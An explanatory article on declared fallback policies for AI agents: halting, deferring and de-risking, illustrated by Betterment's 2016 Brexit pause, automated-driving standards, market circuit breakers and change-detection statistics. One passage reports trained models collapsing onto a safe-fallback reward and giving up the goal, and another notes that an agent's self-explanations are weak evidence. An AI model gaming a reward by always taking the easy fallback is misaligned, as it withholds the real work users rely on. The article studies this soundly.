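# Declared fallback policies: telling users in advance what an AI agent will do when conditions change abruptly

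## Declared fallbacks and the case for them

A declared fallback policy is an advance statement to users of what an AI agent will do when conditions change so abruptly that its normal way of working is no longer reliable. An AI agent here means software that takes actions for a user, such as placing orders, driving a car or operating other programs, without approval of each step. The agent may halt, leaving positions or tasks as they are. It may defer, passing the decision to a person and waiting for an answer. Or it may de-risk, continuing to act but in a way that reduces the possible loss, for example by selling assets or slowing down. Stock exchanges and makers of driverless cars already use such rules. In automated investing, the question of what to tell users beforehand arose one morning in June 2016.

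### The Betterment pause

Betterment is a New York robo-adviser, a firm whose software builds and trades investment portfolios for its clients. On Friday 24 June 2016, the morning after the United Kingdom voted to leave the European Union, it placed no trades from the opening of the US market at 9:30 until about 11:45. It then processed every outstanding transaction, according to American Banker's *Robo Advisers Brexit Trading Freeze Backfires*. Betterment managed $4.8 billion at the time, and Wall Street had its largest sell-off in ten months that day, according to Reuters' *Robo-adviser Betterment suspended trading during Brexit upheaval*.

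Clients had some warning, of a general sort. Betterment holds back trades for the first half hour of every trading day, and its spokesman, Joe Ziemer, said in ThinkAdvisor's *Why Betterment Delayed Trading After Brexit Vote* (2016) that client agreements disclose this. The longer pause rested on a vaguer clause, under which access to accounts might be "limited or unavailable during periods of market volatility", or for a string of other reasons. Clients could not work out from the agreement what would set off a halt or what would end one, as CFA Institute's *Controlling Trading Behavior Is a Slippery Slope for Advisers* (2016) pointed out. On the morning itself Betterment emailed a short note to the financial advisers who used its platform for their own clients, and sent a fuller one after a network of advisers asked when the pause would end. Retail clients got no notice. (ThinkAdvisor reported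 that day that the firm had emailed "clients", which probably meant the advisers.)

Advisers were the angriest. J.R. Robinson, who runs a planning firm in Hawaii, called the pause "a dangerous precedent to keep people from accessing their own money". Michael Kitces, co-founder of the advisers' network, asked why it had lasted until nearly noon when most of the fall was over in half an hour, and raised the case of a client who had wanted to buy at the low. Aaron Klein, head of a risk-analysis firm, thought the pause defensible for retail clients, since Betterment was their adviser, but not for professionals who had hired it to execute their decisions. Others did not object. Pamela Horack, an adviser in North Carolina, said her clients were long-term investors and she was fine with the pause. Rival firms kept trading. Mike Sha, chief executive of SigFig, argued in InvestmentNews' *Betterment's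 move to halt trading following Brexit vote sparks controversy* (2016) that a halt makes sense when trades fail to execute properly, but not just because prices are falling. A reader commenting under RIABiz's *Betterment shut down trading post-Brexit to dodge trading blindly into extraordinary volatility* (2016) criticized Betterment by quoting its own warnings against timing the market.

Betterment answered that it was a fiduciary, legally bound to act in its clients' interest, and a discretionary manager rather than a day-trading platform. Its staff had watched share futures fall overnight and expected a rough opening. They then waited for market makers to return, for prices to settle, and for bid-ask spreads to narrow in the funds the firm uses (the spread is the gap between the buying and selling price, and a wide one makes every trade more expensive). Ziemer added that the daily half-hour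 delay had shielded clients in the flash crash of August 2015. Shidler (2016) reported in *Betterment explains why its Brexit-sparked trading halt on Friday wasn't 'suspended' trading* that the chief executive, Jon Stein, conceded on television that he would put a notice in the app next time.

So Betterment did have something like a trigger and a test for restarting, but its staff applied them by judgment and described them only afterwards. Even then, the firm would not tell American Banker how much volatility would justify a suspension. The debate also lacked figures for what the pause had saved or cost anyone. Of 644 readers who answered a CFA Institute poll, 66% said that advisers should never limit clients' trading without permission, 19% would allow it in the client's best interest and 15% in an extraordinary situation. The respondents were self-selected readers of a newsletter for the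 investment trade, so the split is a rough guide at best. In February 2017, staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission asked robo-advisers to disclose when a human might override the software. Financial Planning's *New SEC robo advisor guidance spotlights disclosure, client communication* tied this request to the Betterment pause.

### Regime change, drift, faults and attacks

Betterment's staff worried about a regime change, an abrupt shift in the conditions an agent works in, after which its past experience is a poor guide. Engineers also use the term "out-of-distribution inputs" for data or situations unlike those on which developers trained and tested a system. Such an input can be isolated, like a sofa lying on an otherwise ordinary motorway, but after a regime change the unfamiliar inputs keep coming.

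Gradual drift can take an agent as far from its training conditions as an abrupt change can, but it happens in small steps, so an alarm set to detect jumps may never go off. Developers have time to retrain the agent, but there is no obvious moment to switch to a fallback. In an ordinary fault, something in the agent or its equipment breaks while the world stays the same. A self-test can often find the broken part, and repairing it fixes the problem, but in a regime change every part may pass its self-test. In an attack, someone creates the strange conditions deliberately and can adjust them after seeing the response.

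These categories blur in practice. Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, compiled nearly 30 reasons why an automated car might have to bring itself to a stop, and sorted them into three groups. The first covers problems that impair driving within the conditions the car was meant for, including broken sensors, software errors, cyberattacks on the traffic management system, flash ice and sudden landslides. The second covers cars that reach the edge of those conditions. They added the third themselves, for what the designers never considered, including combinations of events "beyond imagination" and significant changes that no update had yet covered. Regime changes appear in both the first and third groups.

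An agent cannot always tell at the time what caused an abrupt change. If a price feed drops 30% in a second, the cause could be a market crash, a broken feed or forged data. One fallback can cover all three because it responds to the drop, whatever the cause. The cause matters when someone has to decide whether to restart the agent. A broken feed only needs to be repaired, but after a real crash the old strategy may be unsuitable for months.

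### Fallback and safe state

A fallback policy is the behaviour an agent switches to when its designers or operators no longer trust its normal way of working. The most exact vocabulary for it comes from an engineering standard for automated driving, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (J3016, 2021). The standard defines a fallback as the response when a failure stops the system from driving reliably or when the car leaves its operational design domain, the set of roads, weather and other conditions its makers designed it for.

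Who responds depends on the level of automation. At Level 3, the system prompts a human to take over and keeps driving for at least several seconds. At Levels 4 and 5, it must be able to reach a "minimal risk condition" without help, which SAE International defines as a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue. In one of the standard's examples, a driverless car with a fault turns on its hazard lights, steers to the shoulder, parks and calls for assistance. On the way, it may restrict its speed and manoeuvres, which engineers call limp-home mode. These responses include counterparts to deferring, halting and de-risking. If the human at Level 3 never responds, or a catastrophe disables the driving system altogether, a separate function of the vehicle stops it in its path as a last resort, called the "failure mitigation strategy".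 SAE International (2026) has since reissued the standard with plainer descriptions of the levels, and Level 3 now calls for human driving after "an alert or evident vehicle malfunction".

According to a note in the 2021 edition, performing the task and performing the fallback are distinct functions, and a system that can do one may be unable to do the other. This applies well beyond cars. For example, a program that trades profitably in calm markets may be unable to unwind a portfolio in a panic.

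A safe state is a condition in which the system can remain for a while with little risk. For automated vehicles, the nearest term is the minimal risk condition. In *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*, Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026) adopt a stricter definition, under which a system in a safe state poses no unreasonable risk. They point out that a car may reach its minimal risk condition and still fail that test. Several of them had earlier simulated a remotely driven car that loses its connection on a city street and brakes in a straight line with another vehicle close behind, and concluded that this fallback can be unsafe. A system's least bad option may still be a poor one, and a user who reads only that the agent "will stop safely" cannot tell whether it is.

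*AGENTSAFE* (2025), a governance framework, proposes something closer to limp-home mode for software agents. An agent that behaves anomalously drops to read-only or search-only operation, and any suspect tool or data source is quarantined until someone validates it. For instance, a clinical assistant that tries to open the records of patients outside its clinician's list would lose that access and keep a restricted diagnostic mode.

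"Circuit breaker" has different meanings in three fields. Here it means a market rule that pauses trading after a price move of a set size. In programming, it means code that stops sending requests to a failing service after repeated errors, waits, and then tries again with a test request. This code is itself a small fallback policy, but it deals with faults. In AI safety, the term can also mean a training method that interrupts the internal activity by which a language model produces harmful output. That method targets the model's output, whether or not anything around the model has changed.

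### What a complete declaration contains

Betterment's daily half-hour delay was a small declared fallback. It started and ended at set times, and clients could read about it beforehand. The Brexit pause lacked most of these features. A declaration that a user could rely on has six parts.

- Trigger: the condition that starts the fallback, stated so that a user could recognise it. "Market volatility" is too loose; a spread or a price fall of a given size would do.
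- Action: whether the agent halts, defers or de-risks, and in what order if it may do more than one.
- The state things are left in: what the user owns, owes or has half-finished once the action is complete. On the Brexit morning clients' portfolios stayed as they were and their orders waited in a queue.
- Notice to the user: who hears about it, how and how soon.
- Resume condition: what must be true, and who must agree, before normal working restarts. Kröger and Brettin found this the weak spot in the rules for cars. Under EU rules a fully automated car may leave its minimal risk condition only after its self-checks, an operator or both confirm that the cause has gone, and an ISO standard of 2024 always requires human interaction, but neither the regulations nor the standards set out in detail how the car gets back into traffic.
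- Known exceptions: cases in which the fallback will not work as described. SAE International gives an example in passing: some Level 3 cars can pull over by themselves when there is a clear shoulder alongside, and cannot when there is none.

A travel-booking agent's fallback policy might fit in a few lines. If more than a third of the flights on a route disappear within an hour, the agent stops buying, keeps the bookings it has already made, texts the user and waits for them to approve a new plan. It cannot cancel a payment already in progress.

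### The argument in five premises

There are two arguments for declarations like this. One is about consent. The money or the journey belongs to the user, so the user is entitled to know when the agent will stop obeying. Robinson's complaint was of this kind, and it would stand even if the pause had saved every client money. The other argument is about results, and it needs five premises. The first two support having a fallback, the next two support telling people about it, and the whole argument depends on the fifth.

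1. The agent, or the people who run it, can recognise an abrupt shift in time. Betterment's staff had about twelve hours between the first signs in the futures market and the opening bell. A car that meets flash ice has far less.

2. A simple action prepared beforehand then does better than carrying on or improvising. Suppose that finishing a task is worth 1, that failing costs L, and that the fallback is worth c, somewhere below 1. If p is the chance of success, carrying on is worth p − (1 − p)L on average, so the fallback is the better choice whenever p is below (c + L)/(1 + L). With c at 0.4 and a failure that costs nothing, the threshold is 40%; if a failure costs four times what success brings, it rises to 88%. The trouble after a regime change is that the agent's estimate of p dates from before it, which is the attraction of a fixed rule. Improvising has its supporters too. *Out-of-Distribution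 Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025), a review, describes FORTRESS, a system in which large general-purpose models devise a robot's fallback on the spot, steering clear of known failure states. It also describes the more traditional design by Musau and colleagues, in which switching logic computes the states a machine could reach in the next moments and hands control to a separate safety controller if any of them is dangerous. An operator can describe the safety controller's behaviour to users in advance. With an improvised fallback, the most it can describe is how the agent will go about choosing.

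3. Users who know of the fallback act better than users who do not. They might keep some cash outside the account, stay ready to take the wheel, or choose another product. Eric Roberge, an adviser on Betterment's platform, began to think about that last option once he realised that he did not know how the firm defined extreme volatility or how long a suspension might last.

4. The reactions of everyone else do not undo the gain. A published trigger is public to other traders and other drivers as well, and they may act on it first. Many agents with the same trigger may also all move at once.

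5. The agent will do what its maker declared. Where the fallback is a few lines of ordinary code outside the model, this is largely a matter of testing. Where it is a behaviour that a language model has to learn, training can go wrong in an unexpected direction. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) describes a maze in which a model can either reach the goal or walk to a designated safe square, while hitting a wall or running out of time counts as an error. With the reward for the safe square set at 0.4, two standard training methods taught the model, within a few steps, to head for the safe square every time and give up on the goal. The same collapse followed at every reward tested from 0.3 upwards. One of the standard methods did produce a useful policy when the safe square paid less than the model's current rate of success, which fits the arithmetic above: a beginner that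 seldom reaches the goal earns more by never trying. The paper's own training method avoided the collapse.

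## What sets a fallback off

A fallback only helps if something triggers it in time, which is the first of the five premises. The trigger can be a fixed threshold on a public number, a statistical detector that compares new data with old, or a judgement made when conditions change. An autonomous agent may make that judgement itself.

### Fixed thresholds

The US Securities and Exchange Commission adopted market-wide circuit breakers after the crash of 1987. According to National Law Review, the first level takes effect when the S&P 500 falls 7% from the previous day's close, and the second when it falls 13%. Each stops trading for fifteen minutes, and a fall of 20% ends trading for the day. After 3:25 p.m., only the 20% level applies.

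By 23 March 2020, falls in the index had triggered the 7% halt four times that year. Shearman & Sterling's *Preparing for Market Disruption Circuit Breakers and Discretionary Trading Halts* (2020) attributes the market's fall to the COVID-19 outbreak and a breakdown of talks between oil producers. The rule only required the index to fall 7%, which nobody can dispute afterwards, so it took effect without mentioning epidemics or oil.

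The threshold's weakness is that it measures only how far the index has fallen since the previous close. An index that loses 5% a day for a week ends up almost 23% lower without triggering a halt. The index may also be the wrong thing to measure. On the morning after the Brexit vote it did not fall 7%, so the exchanges stayed open while Betterment's staff worried about spreads in the funds they traded.

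### Detectors that add up evidence

A detector can keep a running total of its readings. The best-known method is the cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in the 1950s. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter on quality control, works through fifteen readings from a process that should average 50, with a standard deviation (the typical spread around the average) of 5. From the eighth reading on, the true average is about 56.5. For a trading agent, the readings might be daily losses or bid-ask spreads. The test handles each reading as follows.

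1. Express the reading as a number of standard deviations above the normal average. The eighth reading is 59.8, which is 1.95 standard deviations above 50.
2. Subtract an allowance, so that ordinary wobbles do not build up. The usual choice is half the size of the shift one wants to catch, here 0.5, which leaves 1.45.
3. Add the result to a running total, and put the total back to zero whenever it would go negative. It stood at 0.14 after the seventh reading and now stands at 1.59.
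4. Raise the alarm when the total passes a limit, here 5.

The next four readings take the total to 2.99, 4.35, 4.98 and 5.91, so the alarm comes at the twelfth reading, the fifth since the change. (A second total, calculated the same way, detects downward shifts.) A conventional threshold for single readings, three standard deviations from the average, would be 65. None of the fifteen readings reached it, so it would have raised no alarm.

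CUSUM detects small, lasting shifts faster than the single-reading threshold does, but it is slower to detect big jumps. With these settings, it raises a false alarm about once in 465 readings when nothing has changed, against once in 370 for the threshold. It catches a shift of one standard deviation after 10.4 readings on average, against 43.9 for the threshold. For a jump of three standard deviations, CUSUM takes 2.6 readings and the threshold takes 2.0. A market crash is usually a big jump, so a crude rule like the 7% halt suits it better than it might seem. According to the chapter, quality engineers often run both methods.

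Anyone who sets the limit has to trade false alarms against delay. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a shift of only a tenth of a standard deviation, too small to spot by eye, that begins at the 500th reading. With a limit of 2, the test detects the shift 60 readings later. A limit of 1 would have detected it sooner, but would also have raised a false alarm at reading 112, long before the shift.

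Their survey also gives the best delay that any test can achieve when false alarms are rare. If T is the average number of readings between false alarms, the delay is roughly

ln(T) / D

where D measures how different the new conditions are from the old. For bell-shaped data with an unchanged spread, D is half the square of the shift in standard deviations. With T at 465 and a shift of one standard deviation, the formula gives about 12 readings, close to the 10.4 above. Making false alarms ten times rarer adds fewer than five readings to the delay, which is cheap. Halving the size of the shift is costly, since it makes the delay four times as long. *Real-time financial surveillance via quickest change-point detection methods* (2015) draws the same lesson for financial data: detection is slow for faint changes and fast for marked ones.

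How long a fallback takes to trigger depends on how often the agent checks conditions. If it needs ten readings to detect a change, checking once a day takes two weeks of trading, which is too slow for a crash. Checking every minute cuts the delay to ten minutes, but a false alarm every 465 readings then means one on most trading days. An agent that checks every minute therefore needs a much stricter limit than one that checks every evening.

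The formula also assumes that readings are independent and that the designer knows what both the normal and the changed conditions look like. Market readings are not independent, because rough days come in clusters, and a run of them can push up the total even when nothing lasting has changed. In a regime change, the designer usually doesn't know in advance what the new conditions will look like.

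When operation resumes after a stoppage, the operator can start the running total at half the limit instead of at zero, in case the problem has not gone away. In the textbook's example, this cuts the time to detect a one-standard-deviation shift from 10.4 readings to 6.4, while false alarms become only slightly more frequent, rising from one in 465 readings to one in 430.

### How many alarms are real

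Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms if the event is rare. Suppose a regime change begins on 0.4% of days, or about one trading day a year. The detector catches 95% of these changes and raises a false alarm on 1% of ordinary days. Over 10,000 days, it catches 38 of the 40 regime changes and raises about 100 false alarms on the 9,960 ordinary days. Only 38 of about 138 alarms are real, or 28%.

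The table shows how this share changes under different assumptions. The last two rows are for two detectors, each as good as the original, whose errors are independent.

| Case | Alarms per year of 250 days | Share that are real |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 95% detection, 1% false alarms | 3.4 | 28% |
| Detection raised to 100% | 3.5 | 29% |
| False alarms cut to 0.1% | 1.2 | 79% |
| True shifts ten times rarer | 2.6 | 4% |
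| Fallback starts if either of two detectors fires | 6.0 | 17% |
| Fallback starts only if both fire | 0.9 | 97% |

Reducing false alarms helps much more than detecting more true shifts, which makes little difference. Requiring two detectors to agree looks best, although it misses almost 10% of true shifts instead of 5%. In practice, two detectors watching the same market will often be wrong at the same time, so the gain would be smaller.

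An alarm may still be worth acting on when only 28% of alarms signal a true shift. If the agent always succeeds on ordinary days and always fails after a true shift, its chance of success after an alarm is 72%. This is between the two thresholds from the second premise, 40% where failure costs nothing and 88% where it is expensive. So an agent that hunts for cheap hotels should ignore the alarm, and one that trades with borrowed money should heed it. A firm that declares a trigger could usefully also declare how many false alarms it expects, since users will experience far more false alarms than real shifts.

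### A threshold on the agent's own uncertainty

CUSUM works by adding up a series of numbers, but a complex agent takes in hundreds of readings at once. Its designers may prefer to check whether current conditions still resemble those the agent was trained on. In *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation*, Zhang (2026) built such a trigger for a simulated local power network. The agent is a neural network that learned by trial and error to set generators, batteries and transformers hour by hour. The trigger works in four steps.

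1. Several further networks, called critics, each predict how well the agent's planned action will turn out. A critic gives a range of possible outcomes with their probabilities. By switching off random parts of each critic, Zhang obtains several predictions from every one.
2. The program averages the predictions and measures how far they lie from that average. This disagreement is the uncertainty score. When conditions are erratic but familiar, the critics predict a wide range of outcomes and agree on it. When conditions are strange, their predictions differ from each other.
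3. Before deployment, Zhang takes situations that played no part in training and keeps only the critical ones, where the agent does much worse than a reference controller. The threshold goes at a low quantile of their scores. With a miss tolerance of 10%, for example, nine tenths of the critical situations score above the threshold.
4. In operation, whenever the score reaches the threshold, a conservative optimiser takes over for that step. This is a conventional program that looks for the cheapest action within the modelled limits on voltage and load.

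At a miss tolerance of 10%, the optimiser stepped in at some point in 75.8% of the test episodes and removed 94.0% of the excess cost from broken network limits that the agent would have incurred in critical situations. At a tolerance of 20%, it stepped in during 61.5% of episodes and removed 88.0% of that cost. The looser tolerance kept most of the benefit, but the fallback still ran in most episodes, so it is closer to a second operating mode than to an emergency measure.

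Zhang also tested the score as a plain detector of abnormal episodes. With eleven critics, a threshold that caught 95% of abnormal episodes also flagged 5.8% of normal ones. If 0.4% of days were abnormal, that threshold would produce about fifteen alarms in a year of 250 days, and only one of them would be real.

The most useful finding is that four standard novelty detectors, which measure how far a situation lies from the training data, were almost as good as Zhang's score at picking out abnormal episodes but of little use for telling which of those would go badly. Zhang's score had a rank correlation of 0.61 with the agent's loss of reward, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is none, while the four detectors scored between −0.16 and −0.22. Many strange situations are harmless, so a trigger that responds only to strangeness will stop the agent unnecessarily.

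The 10% tolerance applies only to the situations used for calibration, which Zhang built from artificial disturbances such as demand surges, solar power failures and price spikes. In a different kind of shock, the critics could agree closely and still be wrong. Their scores also have no common scale, so each newly trained set of critics needs its own threshold. This makes the threshold awkward to declare, because it would change with each update of the agent and would mean nothing to a user.

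### Leaving it to the agent

If nobody has set a numerical threshold in advance, the simplest design for an agent built on a language model is to let the model decide when to trigger the fallback. Two experiments from 2026 give an idea of how well models notice that conditions have changed, and what they do next.

*Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (Han, Qian and colleagues, 2026) put eleven models in charge of the finances of a simulated consumer lender for 132 months. The company started with $15 million in cash. Each month the model could consult four sources of information and then take one action. It could close the books to get an accurate picture of the company, ask investors or lenders for money, or do nothing. Money took one to six months to arrive, and some requests failed. If cash fell below zero, the run ended with a score of zero. The economic conditions came from real history, with the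 dates disguised, and turned from favourable to adverse around months 40 to 60.

Most of the failures happened in those months. Each model played about five runs. Only 16% of all runs lasted to the end, and five of the eleven models never survived. Two experienced finance professionals played the same game and both survived, having built up cash early to an average peak of $181 million. The best model, the small Qwen3.5-9B, peaked at $100 million and survived four runs out of five, while a much larger model of the same family survived only one in five. Average peaks for the ten models other than Qwen3.5-9B ranged from $39 million to $78 million.

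How the models failed matters more for triggers than how they scored. GPT-5.4 analysed its situation in the first month, never repeated the analysis, and did nothing in 99% of months until the money ran out. The larger Qwen model kept making forecasts but never closed the books, so it kept confirming an optimistic plan from the first month and sought funding only when the cash was nearly gone. A judgement trigger would have had no basis for firing in either case, because GPT-5.4 had stopped examining its situation and Qwen had stopped checking its assumptions.

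This test measured how well the models prepared for a downturn, which is harder than noticing one that has begun. The models were not offered a fallback, and they were not compared with a simple rule, such as raising money whenever cash drops below a year's spending. The sample was also small, with two people and a handful of runs per model, and the models date from early 2026 or before.

*When Successful Strategies Fail* (Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) looked more directly at whether agents notice a change. The agents did computing tasks by typing commands. For each task, the researchers took a successful attempt, found a condition it had relied on, such as being able to save files in a certain folder, and changed that condition without telling the agent. They kept the changed task only if the old solution now failed and another one worked. Seven models then tried both versions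 of each task five times.

| Task set | Pairs of tasks | Average success, original | Average success, changed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Endless Terminals | 140 | 84.1% | 53.4% |
| TB-Lite | 118 | 63.6% | 37.6% |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | 87 | 56.2% | 39.8% |

The models struggled partly because they had trouble working out what had changed. When Singh and colleagues described the exact change in the instructions, the models recovered an average of 71.7% of their lost performance in the first task set. A detector outside the agent could give a similar warning, but it would usually report only that something had changed, which is much less helpful.

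The models differed mostly in what they did after recognising the change. GPT-5.5 recognised it in 80.6% of attempts and Grok-4.20 in 80.0%, but GPT-5.5 revised its approach in 77.5% of attempts and Grok-4.20 in only 47.1%. Weaker models tended to repeat commands that had already failed. If the agent's own recognition triggered the fallback, even the strongest model would miss about one change in five. The study gives no false-alarm rate, because the researchers scored recognition only on tasks that had changed.

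GPT-5.5 also built the tasks, and the researchers dropped any changed task that it never solved, which probably inflates its results. Every task had a single change and remained solvable, so the experiment does not show whether an agent would know when to give up. After a real regime change, the goal may be impossible to reach, and the right response is then to stop.

### Rule or discretion

Economists have debated for decades whether officials should decide when to halt trading on a stock exchange or a rule should halt it at a set price. Subrahmanyam (1995) modelled this choice in *On rules versus discretion in procedures to halt trade*. Officials can consider more than the size of the price move, such as volatility and how easily people can still trade, so their halts can be more effective. Lester Telser had argued in 1981, though without a formal model, that rules are better because traders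 can predict them.

The evidence is split. Kim, Yagüe and Yang (2003), in *Trading Halts or Price Limits*, studied the Spanish stock market, which used both methods. The regulator could suspend a share at its discretion, usually because of news, and a separate rule kept each share within 15% of the previous day's close. After suspensions, volatility stayed level and bid-ask spreads narrowed. After a share hit a price limit, volatility rose, and spreads widened if it was the lower limit. This favours discretion, but the comparison is imperfect because the suspended companies were larger and more heavily traded, and the regulator usually gave a reason, which may itself have calmed investors. In an earlier laboratory experiment by Coursey and Dyl, prices adjusted best with no restrictions, less well with price limits and worst with halts.

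Subrahmanyam's case for discretion depends on officials using their extra information for the market's benefit. Marshall, Rogers and Zechman (2023), in *Why Can't I Trade?*, examined how exchanges use their discretion to halt individual shares. They estimated how much of each decision the characteristics of the company and the news could not explain. When this unexplained part was larger, the price was more likely to barely move during the halt, which suggests that the halt was unnecessary, and trading was less likely to resume at an efficient price. They concluded that exchanges were catering to the companies listed on them. The 2018 version of the paper found that halts were less likely for good news than for bad. A firm that runs an AI agent also has its own interests. It may earn fees only while the agent works, or fear bad press if the agent stops.

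The usual objection to rules for AI agents is that no list of triggers will include the shock that actually comes. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) lists encountering situations their designers did not anticipate among the defining features of such agents. The 7% halt partly avoids this problem, since it was triggered during a pandemic even though the rule does not mention pandemics. It would still miss a shock that does not move the index, such as one that makes a single class of bonds impossible to sell.

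A stronger objection is that a capable agent may cope with the change. GPT-5.5 still completed 74.5% of the changed tasks in the first set, and a rule that stopped it at the first sign of change would have prevented all those successes. Developers can also train agents to cope. When Singh and colleagues trained a small model on a mixture of ordinary and changed tasks, its success rate on new changed tasks rose to 27.6%, compared with 11.1% after the same amount of training on ordinary tasks alone, with almost no loss on the original tasks. If agents keep improving at this, the case for stopping them by rule will weaken, at least where mistakes do little harm.

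However, judgement is least reliable when conditions are new, because it rests on experience of the old ones. GPT-5.4-mini succeeded in 94.5% of the original tasks in the first set but only 61.9% of the changed ones. Its record is above the 88% threshold for expensive failures, so an agent relying on that record would carry on when its true chances after the change mean it should stop. Kimi-2.6 did slightly worse on the original tasks, at 92.7%, but much better on the changed ones, at 74.7%, so a good record does not show which agent to trust after a change.

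People's judgement worked better, at least in the finance simulation, where both professionals survived without any rule. But they closed the books in 94% of months, whatever the economy was doing, and their good judgement depended on this routine check, which was almost a rule itself.

Rules and judgement can also be combined, as on US exchanges, where Shearman & Sterling describes both automatic halts and officials' powers to stop trading. For an agent, the safest combination is one in which the agent or its operators can use judgement to start the fallback early but never to cancel a trigger that the firm has declared. Users are then guaranteed that the agent will stop by the time the index is down 7%, and the agent or its operators can still respond to a shock that does not show up in the index. This leads to more false alarms, as in the fifth row of the first table. If an agent's mistakes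 do little harm, the extra false alarms may well outweigh the benefit, and a firm might reasonably leave the decision to the agent and tell users so.

Another drawback of a fixed rule is that other people can see it too. In *The ex ante effects of trade halting rules on informed trading strategies*, Subrahmanyam (1997) found that well-informed traders hold back to avoid setting off a trading halt, which raises small investors' costs. Choosing the threshold partly at random lessens the effect, but the user then gets a range instead of a single number.

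### Which triggers a user can check

Anyone with a phone can check whether a public index has crossed a threshold, both on the day and afterwards. The same goes for other public facts, such as the number of flights still on sale for a route. But the user needs the whole rule, including the starting point and exceptions like the one after 3:25.

Users can, in principle, check a CUSUM trigger that runs on public data. If the firm publishes the series, the normal average and spread, the allowance and the limit, anyone can reproduce every alarm in a spreadsheet. Few users would bother, but one user or journalist is enough to catch a firm whose agent did not stop when it should have.

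An uncertainty score like Zhang's is internal to the system, so users cannot see or interpret it, or tell whether the threshold has changed since the last update. But the firm can publish how often the trigger fired in the past year, how many of those alarms were false, and which known shifts it missed. An outside auditor with access to the logs could confirm those figures.

When judgement alone triggers a fallback, users have nothing to check beforehand, and afterwards they have only the explanation that the firm or the agent chooses to give. A model's account of why it stopped is a weak check because the same model wrote it. A firm that relies on judgement or an internal score can still give users something to check by also publishing a threshold that always triggers the fallback, even if conditions would rarely reach it.

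## Halting the agent

An agent that halts simply stops where it is. It does not sell, undo anything or wait for instructions. Halting is easy to build and to explain, but users can easily mistake "stopped" for "safe". A halted portfolio still gains and loses value with the market. Suppose prices in a turbulent market typically move by 4% over a trading day of six and a half hours. If the moves in different hours are independent, the typical move during a pause as long as Betterment's, two and a quarter hours, is

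4% × √(2.25 / 6.5) ≈ 2.4%

A client with $10,000 and no debts would typically have gained or lost about $240 by the time the agent restarted. A trader who had borrowed enough to hold five times their own money would have gained or lost 12% of their own money.

The risk of halting also depends on who else stops. If one agent halts while everything around it carries on, the risk falls mostly on its user. If all the agents from one maker halt at once, they can block a road or empty a market, and the maker has to help every user at the same time. If a whole market halts, nobody can trade, so no trader is at a disadvantage for being absent. Most of the evidence on halting comes from exchanges, where everyone who trades a share usually has to stop together, a protection that a single halting agent lacks.

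### How an exchange stops trading

The argument for planning halts in advance dates from the stock market crash of October 1987. The Brady Report, a US presidential task force's study of the crash, observed that the disorder had worked as a crude circuit breaker. It preferred a planned mechanism to "the unavoidable circuit breakers of chaos and system failure". The same reasoning applies to an AI agent, which will eventually stop even without a fallback policy, perhaps when it runs out of money or loses its connection.

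The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) describes what happens when the S&P 500 reaches the 7% threshold for a market-wide halt.

1. A central data system receives a new value of the index every second and compares it with the previous day's close.
2. At a fall of 7% it sends an alert to the exchanges, which stop trading in more than 9,000 shares and funds. The options exchanges stop trading in about 900,000 contracts.
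3. For fifteen minutes, traders can still send and cancel orders on most exchanges, but the orders wait in a queue.
4. Each share then reopens through an auction, which gathers the waiting orders and looks for a single price at which to match them.

Trading can halt only once a day at each of the 7% and 13% levels. On 18 March 2020, the New York Stock Exchange's notice to traders gave the reason for the halt and the reopening time, 13:11:17. Betterment's advisers had to ask when its pause would end.

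Even this well-rehearsed halt did not stop all trading at once. The Chicago futures exchange did not receive the automatic alert, so its staff relied on a conference call and halted trading manually about a minute late. Around 4,400 contracts were traded in the meantime, and those trades stood. The options exchanges cancelled about 5,000 trades made after that month's four halts had begun. An agent's maker faces the same problem with orders or payments already in progress when the agent halts, and the declaration should cover them.

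Single shares have their own limits. *Market impacts of circuit breakers* (Guillaumie, Loiacono and colleagues, 2020) explains that the US system draws a band around a share's average price over the previous five minutes. For many shares, the band is 5%, 10% or 20% either way, depending on the share's price. Trading continues inside the band. If the best available prices stay beyond it for 15 seconds, trading in that share stops for five minutes. The 15-second wait gives the market a short time to correct itself, so a brief spike causes no halt. For years the bands were twice as wide near the opening and the close, but the exchanges dropped the wider bands for some shares in February 2020.

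Exchanges have had to revise the market-wide thresholds several times. The original 1988 rule was set in points on the Dow Jones index, and its first level, 250 points, was then a fall of about 12%. As share prices rose, the same number of points became a smaller percentage fall. The exchanges had raised the first level to 350 points by October 1997, but that was only 4.5%. On 27 October, the rule halted trading for the first time, and after the market reopened, prices fell until a second halt closed it for the day. Staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) concluded that the thresholds were too low and that falls of that size did not justify a halt. The exchanges then switched to percentages, with a first level of 10%, but a fall of about 9% in May 2010 did not trigger a halt. The current levels date from 2012. An agent's declared threshold can become outdated in the same way,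 especially if it is an amount of money instead of a percentage.

### Whether pauses calm a market

A trading pause is supposed to give people time to check the news, reconsider their orders and come back as buyers. It helps when frightened or mechanical selling has pushed a price below what informed investors think it is worth, because it gives those investors time to buy. If the price is falling because the company or the economy is worth less, a pause only delays the fall. An agent that halts after a regime change may be in the second situation, where waiting fifteen minutes will not restore the conditions it was built for.

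The four 7% halts of March 2020 went as follows.

| Date | Trading stopped at | Lowest point of the day | Close |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9 March | 9:34:13 | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 | −12.2% | −12.0% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 | −9.8% | −5.2% |

The MWCB Working Group concluded that the halts appeared to have calmed the market "without causing harm". Every share in the index reopened within fifteen minutes of the end of each halt. Price quotes were less volatile after the reopening, falling to about the same volatility as on other turbulent days that spring. On average, the opening and reopening auctions together were about as large as opening auctions in a normal month, so buyers and sellers had not left the market. The reopening on 18 March was the quickest, which the group attributed partly to practice.

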